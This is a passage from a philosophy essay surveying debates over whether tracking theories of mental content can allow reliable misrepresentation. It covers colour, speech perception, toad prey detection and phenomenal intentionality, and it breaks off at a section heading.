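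Mendelovici calls these clean cases of reliable misrepresentation, meaning that they have the features one would expect reliability to bring. The representation is useful to its owner, lasts for many generations, and has a robust causal connection to something in the world. She concedes that tracking theories can allow some reliable misrepresentation, but argues that each of the main theories excludes the clean cases.

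According to optimal-functioning theories, a state represents what it corresponds to when it helps its owner survive or flourish. Michael Tye holds something close to this view. The sweet taste of honey helps people find energy, and when it does, it corresponds to sugar. On this view, then, the taste represents sugar, and since honey contains sugar, the taste is accurate. The taste could be reliably false only if tasting sweetness had never helped anyone.

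In teleosemantics, what a state represents depends instead on its evolutionary history. If the taste corresponded to sugar in our ancestors and helped them for that reason, it represents sugar in us. The theory allows for reliable error if the environment has changed. A state might once have been useful because it occurred in the presence of property P, but now occur in the presence of Q. Everyone alive would then misrepresent Q as P. But if responding to Q is useful too, natural selection will begin to preserve the state for that reason, and in later generations it will represent Q. For color, this would mean that our ancestors lived among objects that really had primitive colors, that the objects then lost them, and that our descendants will see reflectances accurately. This kind of error therefore cannot be a stable condition of a species.

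An anonymous reviewer suggested another way for teleosemantics to allow reliable error. Ruth Millikan holds that a biological mechanism can do its job by accident. A chameleon's skin, for example, has the job of matching whatever the animal sits on. If it fails, a passerby might pity the conspicuous chameleon and move it to a surface that it does match. A system that uses a representation might likewise succeed by luck even though the representation is false. Mendelovici replies that such luck would usually be too irregular to count as reliable. If kind passersby were always at hand, natural selection would begin to favor chameleons for looking pitiful. The accident would then become the normal way of succeeding, and a representation that depended on it would become true.

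Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence excludes clean cases for a different reason. Suppose that the taste of honey represents a simple sweetness that nothing has, and that sugar causes the taste. Fodor's theory assigns this content only if the sugar connection depends on the sweetness connection. That dependence holds only if sugar fails to cause the taste in the possible world most like ours where simple sweetness does not cause it. But our own world is already such a world, since nothing in it has simple sweetness, and sugar causes the taste here. The sugar connection therefore does not depend on the sweetness connection, so the theory does not assign this content.

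As with color, Fodor could appeal to a law that has no instances. But the connection between sugar and the taste would then have to depend on that law, even though sugar explains the taste without it. The only reason to believe in the law would be that his theory requires it.

Mendelovici traces all these difficulties to one source. Tracking theorists have to separate correct uses of a representation from mistaken ones without mentioning truth, because truth is part of what they want to explain. So they pick out occasions on which something else goes well, such as when the state helps its owner, occurs in the kind of situation in which it helped the owner's ancestors, or has an especially strong causal connection. She calls this nonsemantic success, meaning success other than being true. Their theories therefore imply that every false representation has some further defect. This holds when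 someone takes a distant horse for a cow, since the viewing conditions are poor. But in a clean case of reliable misrepresentation, the representation's only defect is that it is false.

The mismatch argument relies on a finding that some experiences of actual people represent something other than what they track. The argument from reliable misrepresentation requires only that clear cases of reliable misrepresentation be possible. A tracking theorist could therefore have a good answer about color, pain and heat and still face the objection that the theory should not settle these cases in advance.

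A tracking theorist might say that clean cases are possible but not actual, and that tracking theories are true of our world but not of every possible world. Mendelovici answers that if a state in some possible world stands in exactly the right tracking relation to sugar but represents something else, then that relation isn't enough to make a state represent sugar. This seems right. A theorist who still wants to explain representation would have to identify the further condition that holds in our world but not in the other.

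### Proving that tomatoes are red without examining one

Excluding clean cases also affects which properties we count as real. Mendelovici argues that tracking theories make it far too easy to establish realism about color, the view that some things are colored.

1. People represent redness.
2. Their representations of redness occur in nonsemantically successful conditions.
3. If people represent a property in nonsemantically successful conditions, then something has that property.
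4. Therefore, something is red.

Introspection supports the first premise. The second is fairly uncontroversial, because seeing red things as red helps people in many ways. The third follows from any theory that rules out misrepresentation in such conditions.

The conclusion might be true, but Mendelovici objects that nobody had to examine a tomato to reach it. People who want to know whether Bigfoot exists look for Bigfoot or for oversized footprints. Likewise, people who want to know whether things are colored should work out what would count as a color and then look at the surfaces of things. The argument skips both steps. She compares this to a well-known problem for theories on which the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. If nobody could think about water unless water existed, a person could prove that water exists just by noticing that they were thinking about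 it.

The same reasoning would apply to wrongness. If thoughts about wrongness got their content by tracking, and if having them was useful, moral realism would follow directly. Tracking theorists can avoid this conclusion by saying that WRONG is a complex concept that gets its content from simpler ones, but this is harder to say about the taste of honey.

The argument's force depends on what "redness" means in the first premise. If it means a type of reflectance, the conclusion is only that some surfaces reflect light in a certain way, which everyone accepts. If it means a simple quality, a tracking theorist will reject the first premise. The argument is damaging only if people can know what their color experiences represent before they know what those experiences track. Much of the dispute between Mendelovici and Artiga is about whether they can.

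### Artiga's replies

Artiga agrees that teleosemantics excludes clean cases but denies that this is a fault. He first points out that it allows many other persistent errors. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an identical circle surrounded by small ones. The mistake happens every time, but it is a by-product of a system that usually gets sizes right. A toad raised in a laboratory where every small moving thing is a food pellet could misrepresent pellets as flies all its life. Mendelovici responds that the size representation in the illusion is accurate for plenty of other circles, so it doesn't meet her definition. The toad's error does meet it but would not survive evolution. They therefore disagree about the long-lasting cases that teleosemantics cannot allow.

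For those cases, Artiga says that the supposed problem is "just a different way of stating the theory." If a state represents whatever feature explains why natural selection favored the system that produces it, then a feature cannot explain the selection without being represented. Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows directly from the theory. She is clearly right. If someone defined a good argument as one that persuades people, it would be fair to object that some bad arguments persuade people, even though the definition implies that none do.

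Artiga also thinks that teleosemantics can distinguish reliability from truth, because it allows some reliable errors. It could therefore offer the proposed explanation of the mistake about the moon. But as Mendelovici points out, it could do so only if the error were recent. People have been lifting things for a long time, and the explanation doesn't require that they began misjudging heaviness only recently.

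Artiga accepts that the third premise, on realism, follows from teleosemantics, and he finds it entirely plausible. In his theory, saying that people represent a property in successful conditions means that the property explains why natural selection favored the relevant system, so the property must have existed.

Mendelovici replies with a parody. Suppose a man holds that he imagines something if and only if it is true. It follows that if he imagines rain tomorrow, it will rain tomorrow. When someone objects, he explains that on his theory "I imagine rain tomorrow" amounts to "It will rain tomorrow," so he is only claiming that if it will rain, it will rain. That is uncontroversial, but it doesn't support his theory of imagination. Similarly, it is uncontroversial that whatever explains a system's selection must have existed, but the link between what explains the selection and what people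 represent is controversial.

The parody defeats the reply as Artiga worded it. But surprising inferences can be legitimate when the theory behind them has independent support. Someone who knows that water is H2O can conclude, without running a test, that a glass of water contains hydrogen. If tracking theories were as well supported as the claim that water is H2O, the third premise would be something people had learned about representation, and using it to prove that tomatoes are red would be no more suspicious than the inference about hydrogen.

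David Bourget suggested to Mendelovici that the tracking theorist could go further and say that nobody is entitled to accept the third premise before establishing realism, the view that the properties people represent exist. The proof would then give no shortcut to realism. She replies that tracking theorists would then have accepted their theories on inadequate evidence, since they have mostly tested them on beavers, frogs and bacteria that respond to magnetic fields. Bourget's suggestion still seems the best reply available, but it requires a tracking theorist to win the argument about color before claiming that the theory is true of people.

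Artiga next argues that scientists routinely infer what must have existed in an animal's evolutionary past from what it evolved to represent. Some researchers think that mammals evolved a tendency to fear spiders. Critics object that only about 35 of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous, so such a fear would hardly have helped. Philosophers have likewise argued that the concept CARBURETOR cannot be innate. According to Artiga, both arguments assume that if an animal innately represents something, that thing existed in its evolutionary past.

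Mendelovici instead reads both arguments as depending on whether the fear or the concept would have been useful. Suppose every spider had been harmless, but spiders had tended to live where scorpions did. A fear that represented spiders as dangerous would have misrepresented them but still saved lives. She grants that something people innately represent probably existed, but the third premise is that it must have. Her reading fits the examples better, though they don't show that useful errors of this kind are common.

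Artiga also replies that the proof is not easy, because its first two premises raise hard empirical questions. To learn what an experience of red represents, scientists would have to discover what sort of situation led natural selection to favor the system that produces it.

Mendelovici agrees that scientists could establish the premises that way, but says there are other ways. We can observe that color experience helps people now and infer that it helped their ancestors, without knowing which property it detected. Introspection or psychological role can show that people represent redness. Artiga, like Millikan, denies that introspection gives special access to content, so the dispute returns to the premise that this argument shares with the mismatch argument.

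She defends that premise by appealing to the disjunction problem. Tracking theorists try to avoid the result that HORSE represents "horse or thin cow on a dark night." If applying a theory were the only way to find out what HORSE represents, they could simply have accepted that result, so they must think they already have some idea of what it represents. Rival tracking theorists also need a common subject to disagree about, because otherwise each would only be describing a favorite kind of tracking.

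This shows that people have some evidence about content that does not come from a theory, but that evidence may not be detailed enough for the realism argument. A person can know that HORSE is not about cows without knowing what horses are made of, and might know that an experience is about red without knowing whether red is a reflectance.

Finally, Artiga claims that teleosemantics is compatible with there being no colors. If scientists found that color experiences had not been tracking anything, the theory would imply that these experiences are not representations at all, and so could not misrepresent anything. They might have arisen through random genetic drift, or as a by-product of something useful. He admits that this view is unattractive but thinks that denying color is unattractive too.

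Mendelovici objects that color experiences obviously represent something. She adds that if there were no colors and color concepts got their content by tracking, nobody would have a concept of color, so nobody could think the true thought that there are no colors. A simpler problem is that people who deny that things are colored usually agree that color experiences track reflectances, and deny only that reflectances are the colors we see. On teleosemantics, the experiences would then accurately represent reflectances. Artiga's reply therefore applies only if color vision tracks nothing, which people who deny that things are colored don't usually believe.

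### Whether color vision is an actual case

A tracking theorist who is untroubled by the mere possibility of reliable misrepresentation may be more concerned about a real example. Gatzia (2023), in *Reliable color misrepresentation and color vision*, argues that human color vision is one. Drawing on Kathleen Akins, she claims that color vision evolved to make objects visible by creating contrast, not to detect their colors.

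Some of her evidence concerns rods, the retinal cells that work in dim light. Rods are most sensitive to light of about 498 nanometers, while the three types of cone peak at about 420, 534 and 564. A strawberry looks brighter than a blueberry in daylight, but the blueberry looks brighter as the light fades and the rods take over, an effect known as the Purkinje shift. This change would be a flaw in an instrument for measuring surfaces, but it makes sense if rods and cones work together to keep as much as possible visible.

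Akins's example of contrast is an art exhibition of murals printed in several inks and lit with colored light. Under red light, a magenta fox disappears because it reflects about as much red light as the wall behind it. A blue alligator reflects very little red light, so it stands out in black. Whether an animal sees the fox depends on the difference between the fox and its background, so natural selection should favor sensitivity to differences.

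Gatzia then argues that the visual system could not recover the properties of surfaces even if that would help. A surface that reflects 20 percent of the light from a 100-unit lamp sends 20 units to the eye, and so does a surface that reflects 80 percent of the light from a 25-unit lamp. Many vision scientists think the brain resolves this ambiguity by estimating the most probable combination of surface and lighting. Dale Purves and his colleagues deny that brains have access to the probabilities this would require. On their empirical ranking theory, the visual system instead ranks each stimulus against past stimuli from similar contexts, and success in survival and reproduction gradually shapes the ranking.

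Suppose that 80 percent of the patches our ancestors saw in bright surroundings sent more than 20 units of light to the eye, but only 30 percent did in dark surroundings. A patch that sends 20 units will then look dark in bright surroundings and fairly light in dark ones. It will look the same whenever the context is the same, so the experience is reliable, even though the visual system never estimates how much light the surface reflects.

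Gatzia concludes that color experiences reliably misrepresent, but her evidence concerns only how the experiences arise and what they are good for. She also needs to show that they attribute a property that surfaces lack. If the color of a tomato is a type of reflectance, an experience of red could be accurate even though the visual system arrived at it by ranking. The tomato looks much the same color in the garden and in the kitchen, so the visual system, however it works, must keep the experience correlated with the surface to some extent. Vision scientists also still dispute the ranking theory.

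Gatzia's account also fits awkwardly with Mendelovici's. Color is a clean case for Mendelovici partly because color experiences have a robust causal connection to reflectance, but Gatzia denies that they track reflectance or any other property of surfaces. If she is right, they seem to track how a stimulus ranks among past stimuli, and a teleosemanticist could propose this rank as their content. That proposal would fail the tests of introspection and psychological role at least as badly as reflectance did, so Gatzia's evidence may support the mismatch argument more than it supports the claim that color experiences are false.

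### Hearing a "d" that nobody pronounced

One mistake in hearing speech seems to be useful because it is a mistake. Dupre explains in *Correspondence and Construction* that people who say "I could make more" at normal speed usually turn the "d" of "could" into a "b," because their lips are already closing for the "m." Listeners hear a "d" anyway. Representing the sound accurately would make the word harder to recognize, and the perceptual system favors recognition.

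Listeners also hear boundaries that are not in the sound. In telling "b" from "p," they hear a "b" if the vocal cords start vibrating within about 30 milliseconds of the release of air and a "p" if they start later. A consonant with a delay of 28 milliseconds therefore sounds more like one with a delay of 15 than like one with a delay of 32. Similarly, a bluish green can look more like a yellowish green than like a greenish blue whose wavelength is closer. Dupre reports that English speakers hear the name "Mitsubishi" as beginning with the syllable "Mit," while Japanese speakers hear "Mi," and there seems to be no good reason to call either group wrong.

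A tracking theorist can answer part of this. Perhaps listeners represent the consonant the speaker intended, in which case they are right to hear a "d." The boundary at 30 milliseconds might be a real division among sounds, although one that interests only creatures who speak. Byrne and Hilbert gave the same answer about types of reflectance, and in both cases the weakness is that only our own responses single out the property.

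Dupre thinks these cases are a serious problem for the view that representations correspond to things in the environment, but he is not satisfied with the suggestion that color and speech perception are always false. If nothing in the environment is yellow, something else must explain why an experience represents yellow and not blue. It is also unclear how such contents could explain what people do. Cognitive scientists normally explain successful behavior as the result of accurate representation and failure as the result of misrepresentation. But if no banana is yellow, someone who hallucinates a blue banana is no more mistaken than someone who sees an ordinary one.

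Mendelovici can answer the point about behavior by distinguishing reliability from truth. The ordinary experience of a banana regularly occurs when bananas are present, and the hallucination does not, so the ordinary experience is a better guide to finding bananas even though both are false. Tracking then explains the success, while content explains other things, such as which colors people judge to be similar and why they expect a dictionary to be heavy on the moon. This position is coherent, but it gives up the usual way of explaining success for color and perhaps for much of perception.

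Explaining what gives such experiences their content is harder. Georges Rey proposes that an experience represents yellow because our perceptual systems would track real yellow if they encountered it. Dupre sees no reason to think they would, since they evolved to respond to the physical stimuli they actually met. Mendelovici raises the same doubt against Fodor, but offers an alternative explanation, that the content comes from phenomenal character.

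Dupre doubts that this could work for speech. Linguists hold that in "Asher wants to dance," the verb "dance" has an unpronounced subject, and that listeners represent this subject to understand the sentence. Listeners are not conscious of it, so phenomenal character cannot give the representation its content. Mendelovici denies that unconscious beliefs have genuine intentionality and could say the same about representations of the unpronounced subject, but she would then need another account of what linguists are describing.

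## The toad's prey detector: whether introspection or cognitive science decides content

In a passage that Mendelovici and Bourget quote from *A Mark of the Mental*, Karen Neander holds that the contents a theory assigns should fit the best scientific explanation of the capacity in question, unless there are strong reasons to think the science is on the wrong track. Linguists reason similarly when they say that listeners represent an unpronounced subject because this helps explain how people understand the sentence. This standard would help Neander with color, since a vision scientist may have good reasons to say that color vision represents reflectance even if nobody notices a reflectance when looking at a tomato. Her main example is the toad, which cannot report what it notices, and she devotes a chapter to how toads catch prey.

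### Worms and antiworms

A toad that detects prey turns toward it, follows it, fixes on it with both eyes, snaps, gulps and wipes its mouth. Only some moving things trigger this behavior, and in the early 1960s the biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began studying which ones.

Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, compared toads' behavior with the activity of their nerve cells. For the behavioral data, twenty toads watched black shapes move across a white background 70 millimeters from their eyes. The shapes were a square with 2.5-millimeter sides and stripes of the same width that were 2, 4, 8 or 10 times as long. A stripe moving in the direction of its length looks like a crawling worm. The laboratory called a stripe moving at right angles to its length an "antiworm."

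The researchers counted how often each toad turned toward each shape. The toads turned more often toward longer worms, up to a point, and steadily less often toward longer antiworms. To compare the two, the researchers calculated (W − A) / (W + A), where W is the turning rate toward a stripe moving as a worm and A is the rate toward the same stripe moving as an antiworm. For example, if a stripe drew 30 turns a minute as a worm and 10 as an antiworm, the value would be 0.5. A value of 1 would mean the toad turned only toward the worm.

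They then compared the behavior with recordings from six types of cell in the toad's visual system.

| Type of cell | Cells recorded | Correlation with behavior, worms | Correlation with behavior, antiworms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, R2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Retina, R3 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Retina, R4 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Thalamus and pretectum, TH3 | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Optic tectum, T5(1) | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
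| Optic tectum, T5(2) | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every cell type's firing matched the toads' behavior toward worms, so only the antiworms distinguish the types. The T5(2) cells of the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the retina, matched best overall. These correlations are not strong evidence by themselves, because they compare average curves for only five sizes, and the recordings and behavioral data came from separate experiments with stripes moving at different speeds.

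The later recordings from freely moving toads in Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* are more convincing. When a worm-like stripe entered the area to which a T5(2) cell responds, the cell's firing rate rose sharply, and the toad began to turn just after the peak. When the same stripe moved as an antiworm, the cell fired once or twice and the toad sat still. After the researchers damaged a region that normally inhibits the tectum, the cells no longer distinguished worms from antiworms, and the toad tried to catch anything that moved. Electrical stimulation of the tectum near these cells made toads behave as if they had seen prey. T5(2) cells therefore probably help cause the toad to hunt.

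Even a healthy toad responds to a shape and not to food as such. It will hunt a black stripe, and Wang and Ewert mention in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads* that leaves moving in the wind can also resemble prey. They suggest that toads stop responding to a repeated stimulus partly so that they don't keep approaching such things.

### Something worm-like, or food

Teleosemanticists agree that an active T5(2) cell represents something, but they disagree about what. Neander argues that it represents something worm-like moving at a certain place in the toad's field of view. She relies on two principles she takes from scientific work on vision. According to the sensitivity principle, a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents. According to the extraction principle, the brain must extract visual content from what the retinas register.

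Ewert's experiments show that T5(2) cells are sensitive to an object's shape and direction of motion, not to whether it is edible. They fire at an inedible black stripe and nearly stop when the same stripe moves as an antiworm. The extraction principle gives the same result. Light from a worm carries information to the retina about the worm's shape and position but not about its nutritional value. A brain could infer from the shape that the object is food, but the biologists' account of how the toad processes what it sees includes no such step.

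Neander also uses the toad against Dretske's 1988 proposal that a state represents whatever is most probable given that the state has occurred. When a T5(2) cell is active, a worm-like thing is always at least as likely to be somewhere in front of the toad as at a particular spot. Dretske's proposal would therefore favor a much vaguer location than the toad can pick out.

Millikan's theory gives a different content because, as with the beaver's tail slap, content depends on when responding to the state was useful. Turning and snapping helped the toad's ancestors only when they swallowed something nourishing, so on Millikan's theory the T5(2) cells represent food.

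When a toad snaps at a black stripe in a laboratory, Millikan's theory implies that its visual state is false. Neander's theory implies that the state is true, because something worm-like is there, and that the toad's only mistake is trying to eat it.

*How Frogs See the World* uses a test like Neander's against Millikan. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, and the paper argues that Millikan's theory leaves these properties out of the content it assigns to frogs' perceptions, although the best explanations of frogs' behavior include them. Millikan could reply that the properties explain how a frog finds food, while the food explains why frogs have the mechanism at all. Neander says that the information-processing approach is mainly meant to explain visual processing, not why the capacity evolved, so her conclusion about the toad depends partly on which of the two we want to explain.

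### Whether the science is independent of the theory

Scientists' descriptions can test a theory of content only if they are consistent and do not already depend on the theory. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) argues that these descriptions meet neither condition. Moths, for example, have ear cells called A2 cells that respond to hunting bats. One group of researchers describes the cells as responding to bats' calls, another refers to a neural representation of the risk of being eaten, and a third mentions only ultrasound.

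Ewert calls the toad's T5(2) cells prey detectors because their activity roughly indicates how likely a stimulus is to belong to the category of prey. This sounds more like Millikan's answer than Neander's. But Ewert determines what belongs to the category by observing what toads try to catch, so an inedible black stripe counts as prey. His use of the word "prey" therefore doesn't favor either theory.

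Neander could set aside the words scientists use and ask which content their explanations require. Those explanations describe T5(2) cells as sensitive to worm-like things. *No Evidential Test* objects that this implies nothing about content unless we also assume that a state must be sensitive to what it represents, and that this assumption comes from Neander's theory, not from the biology.

Mendelovici and Bourget raise much the same objection. They regard the sensitivity principle as a vague statement of a causal theory of content, which people who think content comes from inferences or from phenomenal character would not accept. The extraction principle has the same problem if "extracting" a content means passing along information in Dretske's sense.

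The objection matters a good deal for color. If nothing has primitive red, no visual system has ever been causally sensitive to it. The sensitivity principle would then imply that Mendelovici is wrong about the tomato, regardless of what people notice or infer when they look at it.

A defender of Neander can say that the principle describes how vision scientists work, since they learn what a cell represents largely by finding what makes it fire. Mendelovici and Bourget accept that both principles may be reasonable constraints on what cognitive scientists mean by representation, and deny only that the principles are neutral constraints on the aboutness of ordinary thoughts and experiences.

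Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, doubts that the explanation of the toad needs content. She thinks Neander has clearly won the argument with other teleosemanticists about what the toad represents. But she says that once biologists have found the right cells and specified exactly what makes them fire, they have explained how the toad recognizes prey, and that calling the cells' activity a representation of something worm-like is only a convenient way to describe this process. Egan also thinks that the cells' evolutionary function is identified too late to explain anything, because nobody can say what the cells evolved to respond to without first finding out what they respond to.

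In her view, computational explanations supply their own standard of error. According to one theory of how desert ants find their way home, the ant's brain computes the distance and direction to the nest. An ant that has walked 30 meters east and 40 meters north is 50 meters from its nest. If the state of its brain corresponded to 45 meters, the ant would have miscalculated, whatever its evolutionary history.

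Neander had already argued in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist* (2015) that views of this kind, which she calls content pragmatism, threaten to collapse under pressure into naturalism, dualism or the view that there are no contents. Egan's account of the toad seems close to the last of these. *No Evidential Test* gives a reason to resist Egan's conclusion, because it points out that mainstream psychology routinely explains perception by appealing to the conditions under which it would be accurate. This supports belief in representation more than it supports Neander's account of it, since Millikan's theory also implies that a toad's state can be accurate or inaccurate.

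### Whether introspection is more neutral

Mendelovici and Bourget would replace Neander's principles with introspection and psychological role. Neander can hardly reject introspection altogether, because she introduces her subject with the examples of tasting coffee, remembering a white beach and imagining a walk on Mars. We know from our own experience that such states are about something. Denying that people can tell they are thinking of a beach and not of the inside of a volcano, Mendelovici and Bourget say, comes close to losing sight of what a theory of intentionality is supposed to explain.

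Millikan rejects the idea that we know the contents of our thoughts by introspection, a view she calls meaning rationalism. On her theory, content depends on a history of natural selection and learning, which nobody can observe by reflecting on a thought. *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (Millikan 2000) describes attributions of content as "best guesses" about the effects of natural design. She thinks most contents are fairly determinate, so these guesses can be right or wrong. On this view, someone reflecting on what a color experience represents is also guessing, and has no special authority.

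Millikan can still agree that people usually know when they are thinking of a beach, because her theory would normally give the same answer. The mismatch argument needs the stronger claim that people would notice if their experience of a tomato represented a reflectance. We would expect this if Mendelovici were right that an experience's content is its phenomenal character, but Millikan's theory gives no reason to expect it, so introspection used this way is not neutral between the two views either.

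Introspection is still a fairer test of tracking theories than the sensitivity principle is of Mendelovici's theory. Tracking theories can pass the test of introspection, as they do for thoughts about horses and perhaps for the experience of a round shape. But if nothing has primitive colors, the sensitivity principle rules out our representing them. Introspection is a much easier test for Mendelovici's theory, which could hardly conflict with it because the theory identifies content with the character that introspection finds.

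Unlike introspection, psychological role gives researchers evidence about others, including toads, but that evidence is not neutral among tracking theories. When a toad's T5(2) cells fire, it turns, snaps and swallows, which are sensible things to do with food. Mendelovici and Bourget count behavior appropriate to tomatoes as evidence that someone's experience represents a tomato, and by the same reasoning the toad's behavior suggests that it represents food. This evidence concerns a state's effects, as Millikan's theory does, while Neander's principles concern its causes. Toads also provide little of the evidence from inference and further thought that makes psychological role useful in studying people.

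### Two kinds of representation

Neander assumes that the representation scientists study in toads is the same phenomenon as a memory's being about a beach. She admits in a note that this is partly a stipulation, made to connect traditional discussions of intentionality with contemporary science. Mendelovici and Bourget suggest dropping the assumption. They think that her theory may be a good account of the representation posited by cognitive science, and that it fails only as an account of everyday intentionality.

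Their suggestion would also change the dispute about toads. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that a theory has an indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. In one of its examples, a certain type of neuron might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. Mendelovici and Bourget see no need to assume that every state scientists call a representation has a definite content, as a thought about a beach seems to. "Worm-like thing" and "food" might then both be acceptable descriptions of what the toad's cells represent, and the researchers who described the moth's cells in three ways need not have contradicted one another.

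Kriegel (2013) reaches a similar conclusion in *Two Notions of Mental Representation*. He imagines a brain in a vat, connected to a machine whose random signals happen to match those his own brain has received. Whenever the machine is in a state he calls S1, the brain has an experience just like his own experience of seeing an apple. Some philosophers say that this experience represents an apple, and others say that it represents S1. Kriegel thinks that both are right, because "represents" has two meanings. The experience represents S1 in the objective sense, because it tracks S1, and an apple in the subjective sense, because it presents an apple to the subject.

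Objective and subjective representation can each occur without the other. The rings of a tree track its age but do not present an age to the tree. A soul alone in empty space could have experiences exactly like yours, which would present a world to it without tracking anything. Kriegel thinks the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan are promising accounts of objective representation but seem unsuited to subjective representation.

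Kriegel says that an experience of an apple ordinarily both tracks an apple and presents one, so it takes a fantastic case to separate tracking from presenting. If the mismatch argument is right, an ordinary tomato is enough to separate them, because the experience of its color tracks a reflectance but presents primitive red. The toad's state would be an objective representation of something worm-like or of food. Ewert's recordings do not show whether that state presents anything to the toad.

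Kriegel recognizes that having two concepts of representation does not prove that there are two corresponding properties. One could deny that subjective representation exists, or hold that it consists in some complex kind of objective representation. Tye and Dretske are committed to something like the second view, since they explain what an experience is like by what it represents, and what it represents by tracking. The distinction alone therefore does not refute them. A critic also needs cases in which tracking gives the wrong content, and so has to rely again on something like the mismatch argument.

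Mendelovici and Bourget (2023), in *Facing up to the problem of intentionality*, present their own division as one between problems. The hard problem is to explain everyday intentionality. They compare it to the hard problem of consciousness, because in neither case do current methods offer a clear path to a solution. The easy problems fall into three groups:

- the beliefs and desires by which people ordinarily explain one another's behavior
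- the notions of representation in the sciences of the mind and brain
- a feature of language called intensionality, with an "s." For example, it can be true that Lois believes Superman can fly but false that she believes Clark Kent can fly, although they are the same man.

They argue that naturalistic theories either address only the easy problems or assume without defense that solving these would solve the hard one.

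The division between representation in cognitive science and everyday intentionality is convincing for toads, since biologists can explain how a toad hunts without deciding whether it has experiences. The two seem harder to separate in people. The opponent-process theory of color vision describes how the brain processes information, yet it helps explain why orange looks both reddish and yellowish to us. This would be surprising if the two had nothing to do with each other. Mendelovici and Bourget can reply that a brain process may help produce an experience without having the same content.

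They also allow that the two phenomena may be one, and insist only that this needs an argument. So their division does not show that tracking theories are false, but it does mean that a theory's success with the toad is not yet evidence about the tomato. A tracking theorist could accept the division and claim only to explain representation in cognitive science, but that would be a considerable retreat for Neander, whose main aim was to explain the intentionality of perception.

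### Piccinini's reply

In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, a response to the 2023 paper, Gualtiero Piccinini rejects the view that tracking theorists should retreat. He says that he is interested in the hard problem and that researchers have made progress on it. He thinks that a theory based on phenomenal character cannot succeed in general, because much intentionality is unconscious. He would first explain unconscious intentionality, using brain representations that get their contents partly by tracking the environment, and bring in consciousness when needed.

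He argues that neuroscientists now observe neural representations rather than merely posit them. He also proposes that when people deliberately think about things that don't exist, the brain recombines representations it already has and keeps track of how far the result departs from its general model of the world. It could, for instance, combine representations of a horse and of wings while registering that the world contains no winged horses. This would address a standard objection to tracking theories, that nobody can track what doesn't exist. But it does not obviously apply to color, because a person looking at a tomato does not assemble its red from other qualities or regard the red as imaginary.

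According to the 2023 paper, what a theory of intentionality appeals to must be enough to produce intentionality, and the theory must make correct predictions about particular cases. Piccinini does not see the first requirement as a real problem, because whatever explains intentionality must be enough to produce it. Mendelovici agrees but replies that this does not show that any existing theory explains intentionality. She adds that things without intentionality can share some of its features, such as the possibility of error, so explaining those features may not explain intentionality itself.

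Piccinini objects that it would be unfair to define the problem as explaining the intentionality of conscious experiences and then dismiss progress on everything else. Conscious and unconscious states share important features, including the ability to be about things that are false or do not exist. The complaint seems fair, and he concedes that nobody will fully explain conscious intentionality without explaining consciousness. But he does not answer Mendelovici's claim that tracking theories make wrong predictions about color perception. He says only that existing theories make some progress toward correct predictions.

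Mendelovici suggests that she and Piccinini might agree that it is a substantive claim to say the representation-like features of conscious and unconscious states are the same thing. Piccinini replies that they agree on quite a lot, but he would need to learn more about what conscious states are supposed to have besides being conscious. He also suggests that perceptions have a phenomenal character that discursive thoughts often lack. If he is right, abstract thought is a harder case than color for a theory on which content comes from phenomenal character.

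## Red and the thought that 68 plus 57 is 125: whether phenomenal character matches better

An experience of a ripe tomato has a vivid phenomenal character, but someone who thinks that 68 plus 57 is 125 may notice little more than the words. We might therefore expect Mendelovici's own theory to fit the experience well and the thought badly. Like a tracking theory, it has a rule assigning a content to each state, so the same evidence that counted against reflectance can count against it.

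### The reddish character as the content red

Mendelovici holds that the reddish character of seeing a tomato is identical to the content red. Woodward reports two reasons she gives. First, if they are identical, it is easy to understand how consciousness could give rise to aboutness, whereas the connection stays obscure if character merely constitutes or realizes content. Second, when she looks at a white page, she finds only one whiteness. If character and content were distinct, she would have to choose arbitrarily which of them the whiteness was, or say that it appeared twice.

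This rule assigns the contents that the evidence seemed to favor. The content of a color experience is how the color looks, so it is as simple as the look. Violet is more like red than like yellow because the experience of violet is more like that of red. A neon shade that no ancestor saw is no harder to represent than any other. In the bowl of water at 32 °C, the feeling in one hand has the content cool and the feeling in the other has the content warm, and warmth and cold are opposites with a neutral point between them because they feel that way. The rule doesn't settle whether a feeling of warmth is about the water or the skin, but people can't always settle this by introspection either.

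### Contents as aspects of a state

On what Mendelovici calls the relation view, a person who represents red stands in a relation to something distinct from themselves, the property red. According to her, no object has primitive red, and if so, this property has to be abstract, like a number. She objects that a relation to an abstract entity could not do what experiences do. Seeing a tomato makes a person reach for it and gives them a reason to believe it is there, and it is hard to see how a relation to something outside space and time could do either.

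Mendelovici prefers the aspect view, on which a content is a feature of the person's own state. When a couple dance a waltz, the waltz is the way they are moving, not a third thing to which they are related. Similarly, the content red is a way the experience is. In the abstract of her book, she writes that such contents are "literally in our heads."

Pautz thinks she dismisses the relation view too quickly. A relation to an abstract content might have effects because it depends on brain processing that has those effects. It might simply be in the nature of an experience to give someone a reason to believe its content. He also describes an option from A. N. Prior that she doesn't consider. In "Lina experiences that something is red," the words "experiences that" may work like "it is not the case that," which turns one sentence into another without naming anything. Experience would then not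 be a relation to a content, and the content would not be an aspect of the experience either.

Woodward objects that if a thought has several contents as its aspects, something must join them into one claim. Thinking "I am Caesar" is different from having the ideas "I," "am" and "Caesar" in quick succession. Mendelovici suggests that the contents red and square combine when they are both aspects of the same state, but Woodward replies that this would give only a collection of contents. The problem is worse for arithmetic, because "57 is less than 68" and "68 is less than 57" are made of the same parts, but only the first is true. As Mendelovici points out, nobody has solved the problem for the relation view either, so it doesn't favor her opponents.

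### Whether the match could have failed

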